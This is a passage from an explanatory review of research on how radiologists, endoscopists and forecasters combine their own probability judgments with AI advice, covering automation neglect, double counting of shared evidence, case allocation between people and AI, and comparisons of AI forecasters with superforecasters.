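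### Where the advice helped and where it harmed

The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling patients with a finding from patients without it. If we pick one patient of each kind at random, the AI gives the higher probability to the patient with the finding 85% of the time. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's estimate raised this to 88%, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the AI's predictions didn't.

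Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but it brought their estimates no closer to the specialists' standard. The average gap from that standard was 0.226 without AI or clinical history, and the AI changed it by +0.003, with a standard error of 0.004. The clinical history narrowed the gap by 4%, a small but statistically reliable improvement.

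The average effect of AI advice was about zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with advice when the AI gave a finding a very low probability. When it gave an intermediate probability, their probability judgments and treatment decisions both got worse. Advice also helped radiologists who were uncertain without it, but harmed those who were already confident that a finding was absent.

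Automation neglect can't easily explain the harm from AI predictions in the middle of the range. These predictions may contain little information, but a person who used them properly or ignored them would do no worse than without them.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured it. They took the average absolute difference between the stated probability and the standard. Unlike the Brier score, this measure doesn't reward honest probabilities. Suppose 30% of a group of patients have a finding. A radiologist who says 30% for all of them has an average gap of 0.42, while one who says 0% for all of them has a gap of 0.30. Advice that correctly moved a radiologist from 0% to 30% would look harmful by this measure.

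The treatment decisions are only partly reassuring. These radiologists typically behaved as if a missed finding were twice as bad as a false alarm, so it made sense for them to recommend follow-up at any probability above about a third, even though many of those recommendations would count as mistakes. The researchers estimate that someone who combined both sources correctly would have narrowed the gap substantially even on this measure, which is more reassuring.

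The study is weaker in using the specialists' consensus as the correct answer. If all five missed something faint that the AI detected, the study counts the AI as wrong. Agarwal and colleagues tried several other standards, and the AI's advantage depended heavily on which one they used. When they judged everyone against the consensus of the other radiologists in the experiment, the AI fell from the 78th percentile to between the 43rd and the 48th. That standard is no more neutral, because it counts radiologists' shared mistakes as correct answers.

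The average effect of advice also changed sign depending on the standard. It ranged from a slight improvement (a gap 0.006 smaller) against the specialists' average probability to a clear deterioration (0.019 larger) against the consensus of radiologists who had seen only the X-ray. The pattern that confident predictions helped and uncertain ones hurt held up qualitatively, so it is a safer finding than the claim that the AI outperformed three-quarters of the radiologists.

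### A model of the two errors

To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues used a model that works with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.25. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so on a logarithmic scale they add up. The model describes a radiologist's final judgment as

$$\text{final log-odds} = b \times \log(\text{likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction}) + d \times (\text{log-odds from one's own information})$$

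The likelihood ratio is how many times more common this AI prediction is among patients who have the finding than among those who don't. The weight $b$ measures how strongly the radiologist responds to the AI, and $d$ measures how strongly they respond to their own information. Automation neglect means $b$ is smaller than $d$, and automation bias means $b$ is larger than $d$.

Signal dependence neglect means using the likelihood ratio that would be right for someone who knew only the base rate. The correct ratio counts only what the prediction adds to what the radiologist already knows. A radiologist who combines the evidence perfectly uses the correct ratio and has $b = d = 1$.

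Suppose 20% of patients have a certain disease (odds of 0.25). A doctor examines one of them and estimates 30% (odds of 0.43), and an AI system estimates 60% (odds of 1.5). The AI's odds are six times the base-rate odds, so its estimate by itself has a likelihood ratio of 6. But both estimates are based on the same X-ray, and the doctor's 30% already reflects much of the evidence behind the AI's estimate. Suppose that, after accounting for this overlap, the AI's estimate should only double the doctor's odds.

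| How the doctor combines the estimates | Final odds | Final estimate | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats them as independent, with full weight on the AI | 0.43 × 6 = 2.57 | 72% | 1.40 |
| Treats them as independent, with half weight on the AI ($b = 0.5$) | 0.43 × √6 = 1.05 | 51% | 0.71 |
| Counts only what the AI adds | 0.43 × 2 = 0.86 | 46% | 0.54 |

The first doctor ends up with a probability above both estimates. This would be correct if the evidence were independent, because each estimate would be a separate reason to think the disease more likely than usual. The second doctor shows automation neglect, giving the AI only half the weight appropriate for independent evidence, and still ends up five points too high.

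As the last column shows, the second doctor moved 71% of the way to the AI's estimate, which many researchers would call over-reliance. The same behavior counts as neglect in one framework and over-reliance in the other. Some of the disagreement about whether experts overuse or underuse AI advice may therefore come from how researchers measure reliance.

### Why double counting can make good advice harmful

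If a doctor's only error is automation neglect, they move their estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the AI's advice changes their decision, the new decision is better. Suppose the doctor treats when their estimate of the probability of disease is above 50%, and they start at 30%. If the correct estimate after the advice is 46%, they will end between 30% and 46% and correctly not treat. If it is 72%, they may reach 51% and correctly treat, or stop at 45% and make the same mistake they would have made without the AI.

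Agarwal and colleagues prove this result for doctors who give their own information its full weight ($d = 1$), but it fails for other values of $d$. In their model, a doctor with $d = 0.88$ who starts at 5% and receives an uninformative prediction moves to 7%, because underweighting the doctor's own evidence pulls the estimate toward even odds. This small shift could move the estimate across a threshold.

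Double counting has no such safeguard, so it can carry a doctor past the correct answer, as in the table, or move the doctor in the wrong direction. For example, a radiologist might see a cloudy patch of a kind that the AI usually rates at 60%, but this time the AI gives 30%. The radiologist should lower their estimate, because 30% is a low score for an X-ray with that kind of patch. But if only 15% of patients have the finding, 30% looks like a reason to raise it.

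Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have meant lowering them.

### What the radiologists' estimates suggest

The researchers used 11,420 pairs of judgments with and without AI to compare three versions of the model. In one, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence. In the other two, they allowed for its overlap with their own evidence, either on the finding in question or on all the findings on the X-ray. The independent version fit best, with a misfit score of 3, compared with 32 and 29 for the other two. Its estimates were $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$, so these radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were independent.

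With those weights, the doctor in the example would end up at 43%. That is slightly too low if the AI adds a likelihood ratio of 2, but too high if it adds less than about 1.8. If the AI adds nothing new, the right answer is still 30%, so the doctor is 13 points too high. Radiologists who behave this way give the AI too little weight when it adds new information and too much when it repeats what they have already seen.

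The model also predicts which judgments should improve. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the judgments by how a person who ignored the overlap would revise them, then measured the change in their gap from the specialists' standard. A negative number in this table means that the advice narrowed the gap.

| Predicted move by someone who ignores the overlap | Share of judgments | Observed change | Change with correct use |
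|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than the correct amount | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The model correctly predicted where the advice would help and where it would harm. The average effect was close to zero because the three changes nearly cancel when weighted by their shares. But the model underestimated the size of the effects, predicting changes of only −0.018 in the top row and +0.023 in the bottom row, so it leaves out some of what the radiologists were doing.

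A radiologist's poor calibration can also appear in these estimates as overlap between the radiologist's evidence and the AI's. The radiologists' probabilities averaged 23%, while the specialists' standard counted these findings as present in only about 15% of cases. To work out what the AI added, the researchers compared the best estimate from both sources with the radiologist's own stated probability. If that probability was too high to begin with, the AI would seem to have been a reason to lower it, even if the two had used completely different evidence.

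When Agarwal and colleagues recalibrated the radiologists' own estimates before estimating the weights, the weights changed to $b = 0.60$ and $d = 0.64$, and the automation neglect almost disappeared. The version with double counting still fit best, but its misfit score rose from 3 to 93. So the evidence that radiologists count the X-ray twice is stronger than the evidence that they give the AI too little weight relative to themselves. Both conclusions depend on this model, so they are less firm than the experimental results, which don't depend on it. The researchers also hadn't preregistered the comparison between versions.

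*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) points to a different source of neglect. In its experiment, untrained people online judged whether statements were true, with help from the language model GPT-4o. When the AI was confident, participants were less accurate than they would have been if they had simply followed it. Their beliefs responded to the AI about as much as they should have ($b$ was about right) but too strongly to their own evidence ($d$ was too high). The remedy for these participants would therefore be to reduce their confidence in their own judgment rather than to increase their trust in the AI.

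### Fixed weights and private information

People might produce much the same pattern without thinking about evidence, by averaging their own estimate and the AI's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* rules out another shortcut, reporting whichever number is larger, because the radiologists in the study lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. Averaging is more plausible and harder to rule out. One test would be to look at cases in which both estimates are above the base rate. Someone who averages them will end up between the two, while someone who treats them as independent and gives both full weight will end up above both.

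*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* provides evidence that people average their own predictions with an algorithm's. Participants in an online experiment predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions, and they sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had such information, which raised their prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

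Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units, and the manager knows that a customer is about to order another 50. The manager's own forecast of 150 is right, but averaging it with the algorithm's reduces it to 125. For the next product, the manager has no extra information, only a hunch that sales will be 140. Averaging gives 120, when the manager should have accepted the algorithm's 100. The manager gives the advice a weight of one half both times, which looks sensible across the two products, but the correct weight was zero for the first and one for the second.

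Radiologists' private information is also more useful for some patients than for others. The clinical history may settle the question for one patient and add nothing for another. A weight on the AI's advice that is reasonable on average would then be too high for the first patient and too low for the second.

In a second experiment from the same research, showing participants which facts the algorithm had used reduced their errors by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it used them. In a third, encouraging participants to stop averaging and to adjust the algorithm's number only for what they alone knew reduced errors by 34%.

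*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends asking an expert how far the algorithm's forecast should move to account for information it didn't use, instead of asking for a complete forecast. In the paper's mathematical models, this gives more accurate predictions when people's judgments contain random error. The radiologist would be asked how much the history should change the AI's 60%, and could then leave the X-ray out of the answer to avoid counting it twice. But leaving it out loses anything the radiologist saw in the image that the AI missed, so the method suits cases in which the AI reads the shared evidence at least as well as the expert.

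Knowing what information the AI uses isn't enough to stop experts from counting shared evidence twice. Before the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment could begin, they had to answer correctly whether the algorithm used the clinical history as well as the X-ray. They knew it used only the X-ray, which they could also see, but they still seem to have treated its prediction as separate evidence.

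### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

If people combine evidence badly, it may be better to let either the person or the AI decide alone. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction for each case to work out whether the case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its advice improved the radiologists' estimates, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without its advice. As a result, the radiologist with AI advice was the best choice in few cases.

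The right division of cases between radiologists and AI also depends on what errors cost. The researchers priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed finding. For airspace opacity, if a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because its errors cost too little to justify paying a radiologist to prevent them. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with sending every case to unassisted radiologists, this division would reduce the cost of errors and save about $4.90 of reading time per case.

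If radiologists combined evidence correctly, it would never be worth hiding AI advice from them, and once misses were treated as serious, the best policy would send many more cases to radiologists with that advice. The case for keeping radiologists and AI separate therefore depends on how radiologists behave now, and better training or a better way of asking for their judgments could weaken it.

RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, and the physician Eric Topol have proposed several ways to apply the idea in medical practice. One is to let an AI system clear normal scans and send only abnormal ones to a radiologist. They want pilot programs in real clinics first, which seems right, because the calculation above considers only one finding at a time. A real X-ray may contain both an easy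 finding and a difficult one, and a hospital can't split the image between the AI system and a radiologist. Radiologists who know that they see only difficult cases might also judge them differently.

The fact-checking experiment is a useful check because the researchers tested the policies they had calculated instead of only estimating their effects. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and gave the other statements to people along with the AI's estimate. In this policy, showing people the estimate added almost nothing, which agrees with the radiology result. But when people had to decide every case, those who saw the AI's estimates did significantly better than those who didn't. Withholding the advice in that setting would therefore have been a mistake for organizations that can't automate decisions.

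*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, suggests why the answer might vary from one setting to another. It treats the benefit of advice as the value of what the AI adds minus the loss from using it badly. When the overlap between people's information and the AI's is small, even people who ignore that overlap benefit from advice. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI system makes their decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. When it is large, an assisted person is never the best choice, and the decision should go to the person alone or, once the AI is good enough, to the AI alone.

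This fits the chest X-ray experiment, in which the AI had only information that the radiologists could also see. It also suggests that a system trained on something the expert never looks at, such as thousands of past laboratory results, would give more useful advice than one that reads the same image slightly more accurately. The paper doesn't test the theory on data, and it would be difficult to measure how much the AI's information overlaps with the expert's in a real hospital.

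### An older AI system and little practice

CheXpert is an image classifier from 2019 that produces only probabilities. Current AI systems are far more capable, and many can read a clinical history and explain their answers. The radiologists' advantage over CheXpert came partly from information it couldn't use, so they might have less to add to a newer system's predictions. The newer system's explanations ("the opacity in the left lung suggests ...") might also help people notice shared evidence, or might make them more likely to count it twice. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions apply to generative AI.

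The fact-checking study estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. With the new model, the best policy still sent some statements to people, but far fewer, and it did only negligibly better than letting the AI decide everything. The estimate involved no new experiment with people, and it assumes that they would respond to a given probability from the new model exactly as they had responded to the same probability from the old one.

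The radiologists also had little time to learn about the AI. They read about its accuracy, watched a video and looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions. About 60% had used some AI tool for radiology before, but probably not this one. A $120 bonus for accuracy made no clear difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. Lack of experience with the AI is harder to rule out, because people need to see many cases to learn when an adviser is wrong.

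Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. If the early rejections were mostly mistakes, then automation neglect fades with practice, and short experiments exaggerate it.

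But radiologists can come to agree with an AI system without learning to use it well. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the same period, and busier radiologists may simply accept more of what the system flags. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but mortality is too crude a measure to show whether diagnoses improved. Separating learning from deference would require knowing whether the rejections that radiologists stopped making were mainly mistaken. More agreement also doesn't show that radiologists have stopped counting shared evidence twice. If they give the AI more weight while ignoring the overlap in evidence, their probability estimates will overshoot by more.

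Radiologists also differed widely in how much AI advice helped them. In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% did better on average with it. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed data from the same 227 radiologists on 15 findings to look for what explained these differences. Their yes-or-no accuracy rose slightly, from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the advice. Radiologists who were one standard deviation better on this measure gained about half a percentage point more.

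This makes sense if knowing when they are likely to be wrong helps people decide when to listen to advice. But comparing average confidence with average accuracy is a rough test of calibration, because overconfidence on some cases can cancel out underconfidence on others. When Martin used a finer measure that compares confidence with accuracy within ten confidence bands, the association was weaker and no longer statistically reliable.

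## The view that AI advice makes probability judgments better

A more optimistic view holds that the benefits of AI advice usually outweigh the harm from anchoring and double counting. An AI system often has information that the expert lacks. Even when it doesn't, it makes different mistakes from the expert, so combining the two estimates cancels part of each one's error. On this view, people also use imperfect advice well enough to get much of the benefit, so their judgments improve on average even though the advice sometimes misleads them.

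The argument about canceling errors has an exact form for the Brier score. If two judges give probabilities $f$ and $g$ for the same event, and $o$ is the outcome, then

$$\left(\frac{f+g}{2}-o\right)^2 = \frac{(f-o)^2+(g-o)^2}{2} - \frac{(f-g)^2}{4}$$

Suppose a doctor estimates a 30% chance that a patient has a disease, an AI estimates 60%, and the patient has it. The doctor's squared error is 0.49 and the AI's is 0.16, for an average of 0.325. The average of their estimates, 45%, has a squared error of 0.3025. This is 0.0225 lower than the average of their errors, a reduction equal to a quarter of the squared difference between the two estimates. The reduction would be the same if the patient were healthy.

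When an expert and an AI system disagree, averaging their probabilities always beats choosing one of the two at random, and the gain grows with the disagreement. Over many cases, the average beats the better judge only if the two judges' Brier scores differ by less than half their average squared disagreement. If a doctor and an AI system typically disagree by 30 percentage points, the gap between their scores has to be smaller than 0.045. An expert can therefore gain from a system that is somewhat worse than they are, but an expert with a much better system might do best to copy its probabilities.

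### A test with 991 online forecasters

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, ran an early test of this view with language models. In November 2023 they asked 991 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific to predict six quantities for the end of December. These included the closing value of the Dow Jones Transportation Average and the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea that month.

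Every participant had a chatbot to consult. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster, one of the few people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Another group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model, instructed not to give forecasts.

Compared with the control group, average error was 24% lower with the careful assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one. The difference between the assistants was not statistically significant, and its direction depended on one question, about the total computing power of the bitcoin network. Some participants seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead, a mistake that was less common with the overconfident assistant. Without that question, the reductions were 41% with the careful assistant and 29% with the overconfident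 one. The researchers excluded it after seeing the data, so the ranking of the assistants is much less secure than the finding that both groups had lower error than the control group.

The overconfident assistant is a useful test of whether people can cope with bad advice. When the researchers asked it directly how many people would arrive by sea, its answer was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the careful assistant. Yet participants who used the overconfident assistant did about as well on that question as the control group. They may have discounted its numbers, or got better ones from it by talking the question through. The researchers also trimmed the most extreme errors before comparing the groups, which could hide some participants who copied a wildly wrong number.

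The experiment did not measure calibration. Each main question asked for a single number, without a probability or range, and the researchers scored it by its distance from the true value. Participants stated probabilities for three short questions beforehand, but the researchers used these answers only to sort them by skill. A forecaster could therefore have become both more accurate and far too confident without the experiment detecting it.

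The participants in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment weren't selected for expertise. Someone who doesn't know whether a stock index is in the thousands or the tens of thousands could gain a lot from an assistant that provides the figure, but a financial analyst would gain nothing from it. The assistants helped the more and less skilled halves of the sample about equally, but skill was measured weakly, using only three probability questions and some guesses about other people's answers. The control group also had a chatbot, so the experiment compares better AI with worse AI. Schoenegger and colleagues thought it unlikely that people would have done better without AI, but they didn't include a group without it.

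*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), a smaller study, scored probabilities and included people without AI. It put 78 students and other adults in Berkeley into teams of three, and gave 14 of the 26 teams access to one of four language models. It concludes that differences between the people predicted performance with AI better than differences between the models did. It sorts the AI users into "automators", who mostly adopted the model's answer, "validators", who used it to check their own guess, and "cyborgs", who worked back and forth with it. Participants were not assigned to these styles, and style was correlated with skill, so the study can't show that switching styles would improve a person's forecasts.

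### SAGE and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition

A larger body of evidence comes from just before language models became useful for forecasting. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether people and statistical models together could predict world events better than people alone. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one entrant, SAGE. Over eight months in 2019, 547 people used it to forecast up to 398 questions on subjects such as elections, oil prices and flu cases. Another 538 people forecast the same questions on a separate platform that had no machine forecasts.

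SAGE's best official method for combining forecasts had a Brier score of 0.3065, against 0.3398 for the best method on the human-only platform. (These scores run from 0 to 2 because they add up the squared gaps for every possible answer.) A 10% improvement over eight months of real questions is respectable, but the machine forecasts may account for little of it. Applying SAGE's way of combining human forecasts to the human-only group produced 31% of the improvement. Pooling the human forecasts from both platforms brought the share to 97%. SAGE's winning method had used both pools, so it drew on about twice as many people as its rival. Adding the models' forecasts supplied the last 3%.

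The models may also have helped indirectly, by improving the forecasts of people who saw their predictions. The researchers randomly assigned SAGE's users to see only historical data, to see a model's forecast as well, or to see the forecast and adjust the model's settings. On questions that suited the team's strongest model, the combined forecasts of people who could see a model's prediction scored 6% better than those of people who couldn't, though this difference was not statistically significant by itself.

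Among individuals, the more skilled forecasters benefited. Among the most accurate quarter of forecasts, those made with a model's prediction on the screen were better than those made without it, while the typical forecast hardly changed. But scores were also more spread out in the group that saw a fixed model forecast than in any other, so the pattern may also mean that the predictions improved some people's answers and damaged others'.

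The models helped most clearly by covering more questions. When Benjamin and colleagues randomly deleted human forecasts to simulate a shortage of forecasters, the combined score worsened more slowly if the models' forecasts were included.

Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, used data from an earlier SAGE tournament to estimate how much weight people gave the models' forecasts. SAGE didn't collect people's own estimates before showing them the model's, so the researchers compared the forecasts of people who saw the model with those of people who didn't, and calculated the weight that would account for the difference. The average weight on the model was 14%, a little less than Murphy and Winkler's weather forecasters gave PEATMOS.

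More skilled forecasters gave the model's predictions a weight of about 15%, and less skilled ones about 7%. The skilled group also moved toward the model more on questions where it was outperforming most people. This is good evidence that some people can tell when advice is worth heeding. Good use of the model could instead have made these forecasters look skilled, but this is less likely because Abeliuk and colleagues measured skill on separate questions that had no machine forecast. Their simulations suggest that simply trusting the models more would not have helped much, because the models were no better than the people overall and the gains from good predictions would have come with losses from bad ones.

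People's opinions about machines seem to affect their use of advice less than one might expect. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, by Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), reports two studies of geopolitical forecasting in which participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, they most liked advice from a mix of humans and algorithms. These preferences didn't affect how far participants moved their estimates toward the advice. That depended mainly on how far the advice was from their own estimate and how confident the adviser was relative to them. An organization therefore can't learn from a survey of attitudes whether its forecasters will use an AI system.

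### When everyone consults the same AI

Averaging works for crowds for the same reason it works for two judges, but advice can reduce the benefit. Suppose the evidence on a question justifies a probability of 50%, and four forecasters say 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%. Their average error is 15 points, but the mean of their forecasts is 50%. If they all see an AI estimate of 60% and move halfway toward it, their average error falls to 7.5 points, but the mean rises to 55%.

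| | Individual estimates | Average individual miss | Group mean | Group's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered group, no AI | 30, 40, 60, 70 | 15 | 50 | 0 |
| Scattered group, with AI | 45, 50, 60, 65 | 7.5 | 55 | 5 |
| Group that errs together, no AI | 20, 25, 35, 40 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Group that errs together, with AI | 40, 42.5, 47.5, 50 | 5 | 45 | 5 |

In the scattered group, every member moves closer to 50% except the third, who doesn't move. The group as a whole gets worse because its members' errors used to cancel, and now everyone has absorbed part of the same error. In the bottom half of the table, the forecasters all started too low, so averaging didn't reduce their error. The AI errs in the opposite direction, so its advice improves both the individual forecasts and the group's. Whether shared advice harms a crowd therefore depends on how much of their error the members already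 shared.

Abeliuk and colleagues found direct evidence that advice narrows the range of opinion. The variance across forecasters fell from 0.073 to 0.052 when they could see the model's prediction. This is nearly the drop that a 14% weight should produce, since moving everyone 14% of the way toward one point reduces the variance to 0.86 squared, or 74%, of its original value. Lower diversity need not reduce accuracy, and in the later SAGE tournament, the crowds that had seen model forecasts did slightly better.

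In the experiment with the two chatbots, the effect on group accuracy depended on the assistant and on whether the bitcoin question was included. Without that question, the overconfident assistant cut the average individual error from 0.67 to 0.47 (in units of the control group's spread) but raised the error of the group's median from 0.15 to 0.28, the same pattern as in the top half of the table. The careful assistant reduced both errors, to 0.40 and 0.11. With the bitcoin question included, the overconfident assistant's group had the most accurate median. Schoenegger and colleagues had predicted that assistants would make groups less accurate, but they concluded that their data did not settle whether this was true.

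The same issue arises when the forecasters are AI systems. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. Giving each agent a different part of the evidence reduced herding.

Shared AI advice also makes it harder to calibrate combined forecasts. The average of many forecasts tends to be underconfident because each forecaster holds only part of the evidence, so tournament organizers often push the average closer to 0 or 1. If the forecasters have all relied on one AI estimate, they hold less separate evidence than the same number of independent forecasters, and the usual adjustment would push the average too far. Organizers can guard against this by collecting forecasts before showing the AI's estimate, then adding that estimate to the average once, weighted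 by its track record. An organization can do this within a single team, but it is harder when forecasters in many organizations have privately asked the same language model.

### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

SAGE's statistical models were roughly as good as its human forecasters. Current AI systems are compared with superforecasters, a higher standard. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark. ForecastBench uses some questions generated from data series, such as stock prices, and others taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on the data questions in May. By July the leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the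 superforecasters' median on the market questions, which more often concern one-off events.

The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human record that is no longer updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

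In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous critic Dominus (2026) raises a different problem with the market questions. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price, and Dominus calculated that none of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August had reliably beaten that price. Most of those with enough resolved questions had done worse than the price, and the superforecasters' median hadn't beaten it either. Parity between the best people and the best machines on these questions may therefore mean that both stayed close to a price they had seen.

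Live contests avoid the first objection. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by about 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the gap at 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so averaging does not make up for having many poor forecasters in a group.

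In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament open to both people and AI. He works with a company that enters such agents, but his observation agrees with the other results. These comparisons all involve unusually good forecasters. Most people who estimate probabilities for a living have no comparable record, so a leading AI system is probably better than they are on questions of this type.

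### What a person adds to a better AI

Estimates from a less accurate judge can still improve those of a more accurate one. Suppose an AI system's estimates typically miss by 10 percentage points and a person's by 20, and their errors are unrelated. The accuracy of the combined estimate depends on how much weight each one gets.

| Weight on the AI's estimate | Typical miss of the combined estimate |
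|---|---|
| 0% (the person alone) | 20 |
| 14% (the average in SAGE) | 17.3 |
| 50% | 11.2 |
| 80% | 8.9 |
| 100% (the AI alone) | 10 |

The advice improves the person's estimates in every row after the first. But the combined estimates are better than the AI's own only if the AI gets more than 60% of the weight, and even at the best weight the improvement is about one point. If the person's and the AI's errors are correlated, the improvement is smaller, and at a correlation of 0.5 in this example the best weight on the person is zero. A study can therefore correctly find that AI advice improves experts' estimates even when the combined estimates are worse than the AI's own.

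Whether people can improve on an AI's forecasts depends on how their errors differ from the AI's. In SAGE, the scores of the best model and the best combination of human forecasts had a correlation of only 0.3 across questions, so fairly often one did well where the other did badly. Benjamin and colleagues could not find simple features of a question that predicted which would do better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than busy prediction markets, but its forecasts differed enough from the market prices to be worth combining with them.

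The value of human input also varies between tasks in ways that are hard to guess. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on retail demand in which automated forecasts did best over short horizons and under high uncertainty, while human involvement helped in stable markets over long horizons. One might have expected people to help most when conditions were uncertain.

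Any advantage of combining people with AI may not last. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where they say a human partner made a real difference to how well computers played between about 1994 and 2004, but stopped doing so once the programs became much stronger than any player. The comparison may be too pessimistic for experts who have private information, because a chess program has the complete position, while an AI system given a patient's file lacks what a doctor learns from seeing the patient.

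### Endoscopists who followed good advice more than bad

A person can improve on a better adviser only by knowing when to overrule it. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) provides the best medical evidence that doctors can do this. Twenty-one endoscopists, ten of them experts, watched 504 short videos of growths in the colon and judged whether each growth was an adenoma, a type that can become cancer. At first the AI only marked where the growth was. At least two weeks later, the endoscopists watched the same videos again with the AI's running diagnosis on the screen. Their judgments were checked against laboratory examination of the tissue.

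The endoscopists were right 76.8% of the time without the AI's diagnosis and 80.2% with it. Correct advice multiplied their odds of being right by 3.5, while wrong advice divided those odds by 1.85. Their accuracy rose overall because correct advice had the larger effect and was far more common.

A Bayesian gives more weight to an opinion that is more likely to be correct, and the endoscopists roughly did this. They rated their own confidence and, in the second session, how confident the AI seemed. Both ratings tracked accuracy. The endoscopists' first diagnoses were right 64% of the time when their confidence was very low and 85% when it was very high. The AI was right 67% of the time when it seemed very unsure and 91% when it seemed very sure. The ratings also predicted whether endoscopists who disagreed with the AI would switch to its diagnosis. They switched in 28% of cases when the AI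 seemed very unsure and 89% when it seemed very sure. Their own confidence mattered less, as they switched in 70% of cases when it had been very low and 60% when it had been very high.

This shows that the endoscopists adjusted in the right direction, but not whether they adjusted by the right amount. They chose among verbal levels of confidence instead of stating probabilities, so nobody can calculate their calibration from these data. Everyone did the session without AI first, and no group repeated the task without AI, so practice or ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the changes.

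Reverberi and colleagues also write that the team of doctor and AI outperformed both of its members. The claim that it outperformed doctors alone is safer than the claim that it outperformed the AI, which depends on how one scores cases where the AI seemed undecided. If those cases count as errors, the AI was right 72.9% of the time as the endoscopists read its output, clearly below the team's 80.2%. Excluding them raises the AI's accuracy to 84.9%, above the team's. When a computer program read the same output and undecided cases counted as errors, the AI was right 79.3% of the time, almost the same as the team.

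The result differs from that of Agarwal and colleagues, whose radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI's probabilities. One possible reason is that the endoscopists could watch the AI's diagnosis change or disappear from moment to moment, and took this as a sign of uncertainty. Another is that many of them had more to learn from the AI. The odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 61% among the non-experts but only 15% among the experts, whose accuracy was already close to the AI's.

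To use advice this way, people need a fair idea of how accurate they are. Suppose an AI system is right on 75% of cases and two people are each right on 60%. One knows this and defers whenever the AI disagrees, which raises their accuracy to 75%. The other believes they are right on 90%, rejects the advice and stays at 60%. Underestimating oneself can also lower accuracy. Someone who is right on 85% of cases but believes it is 60% would defer to the same AI and drop to 75%.

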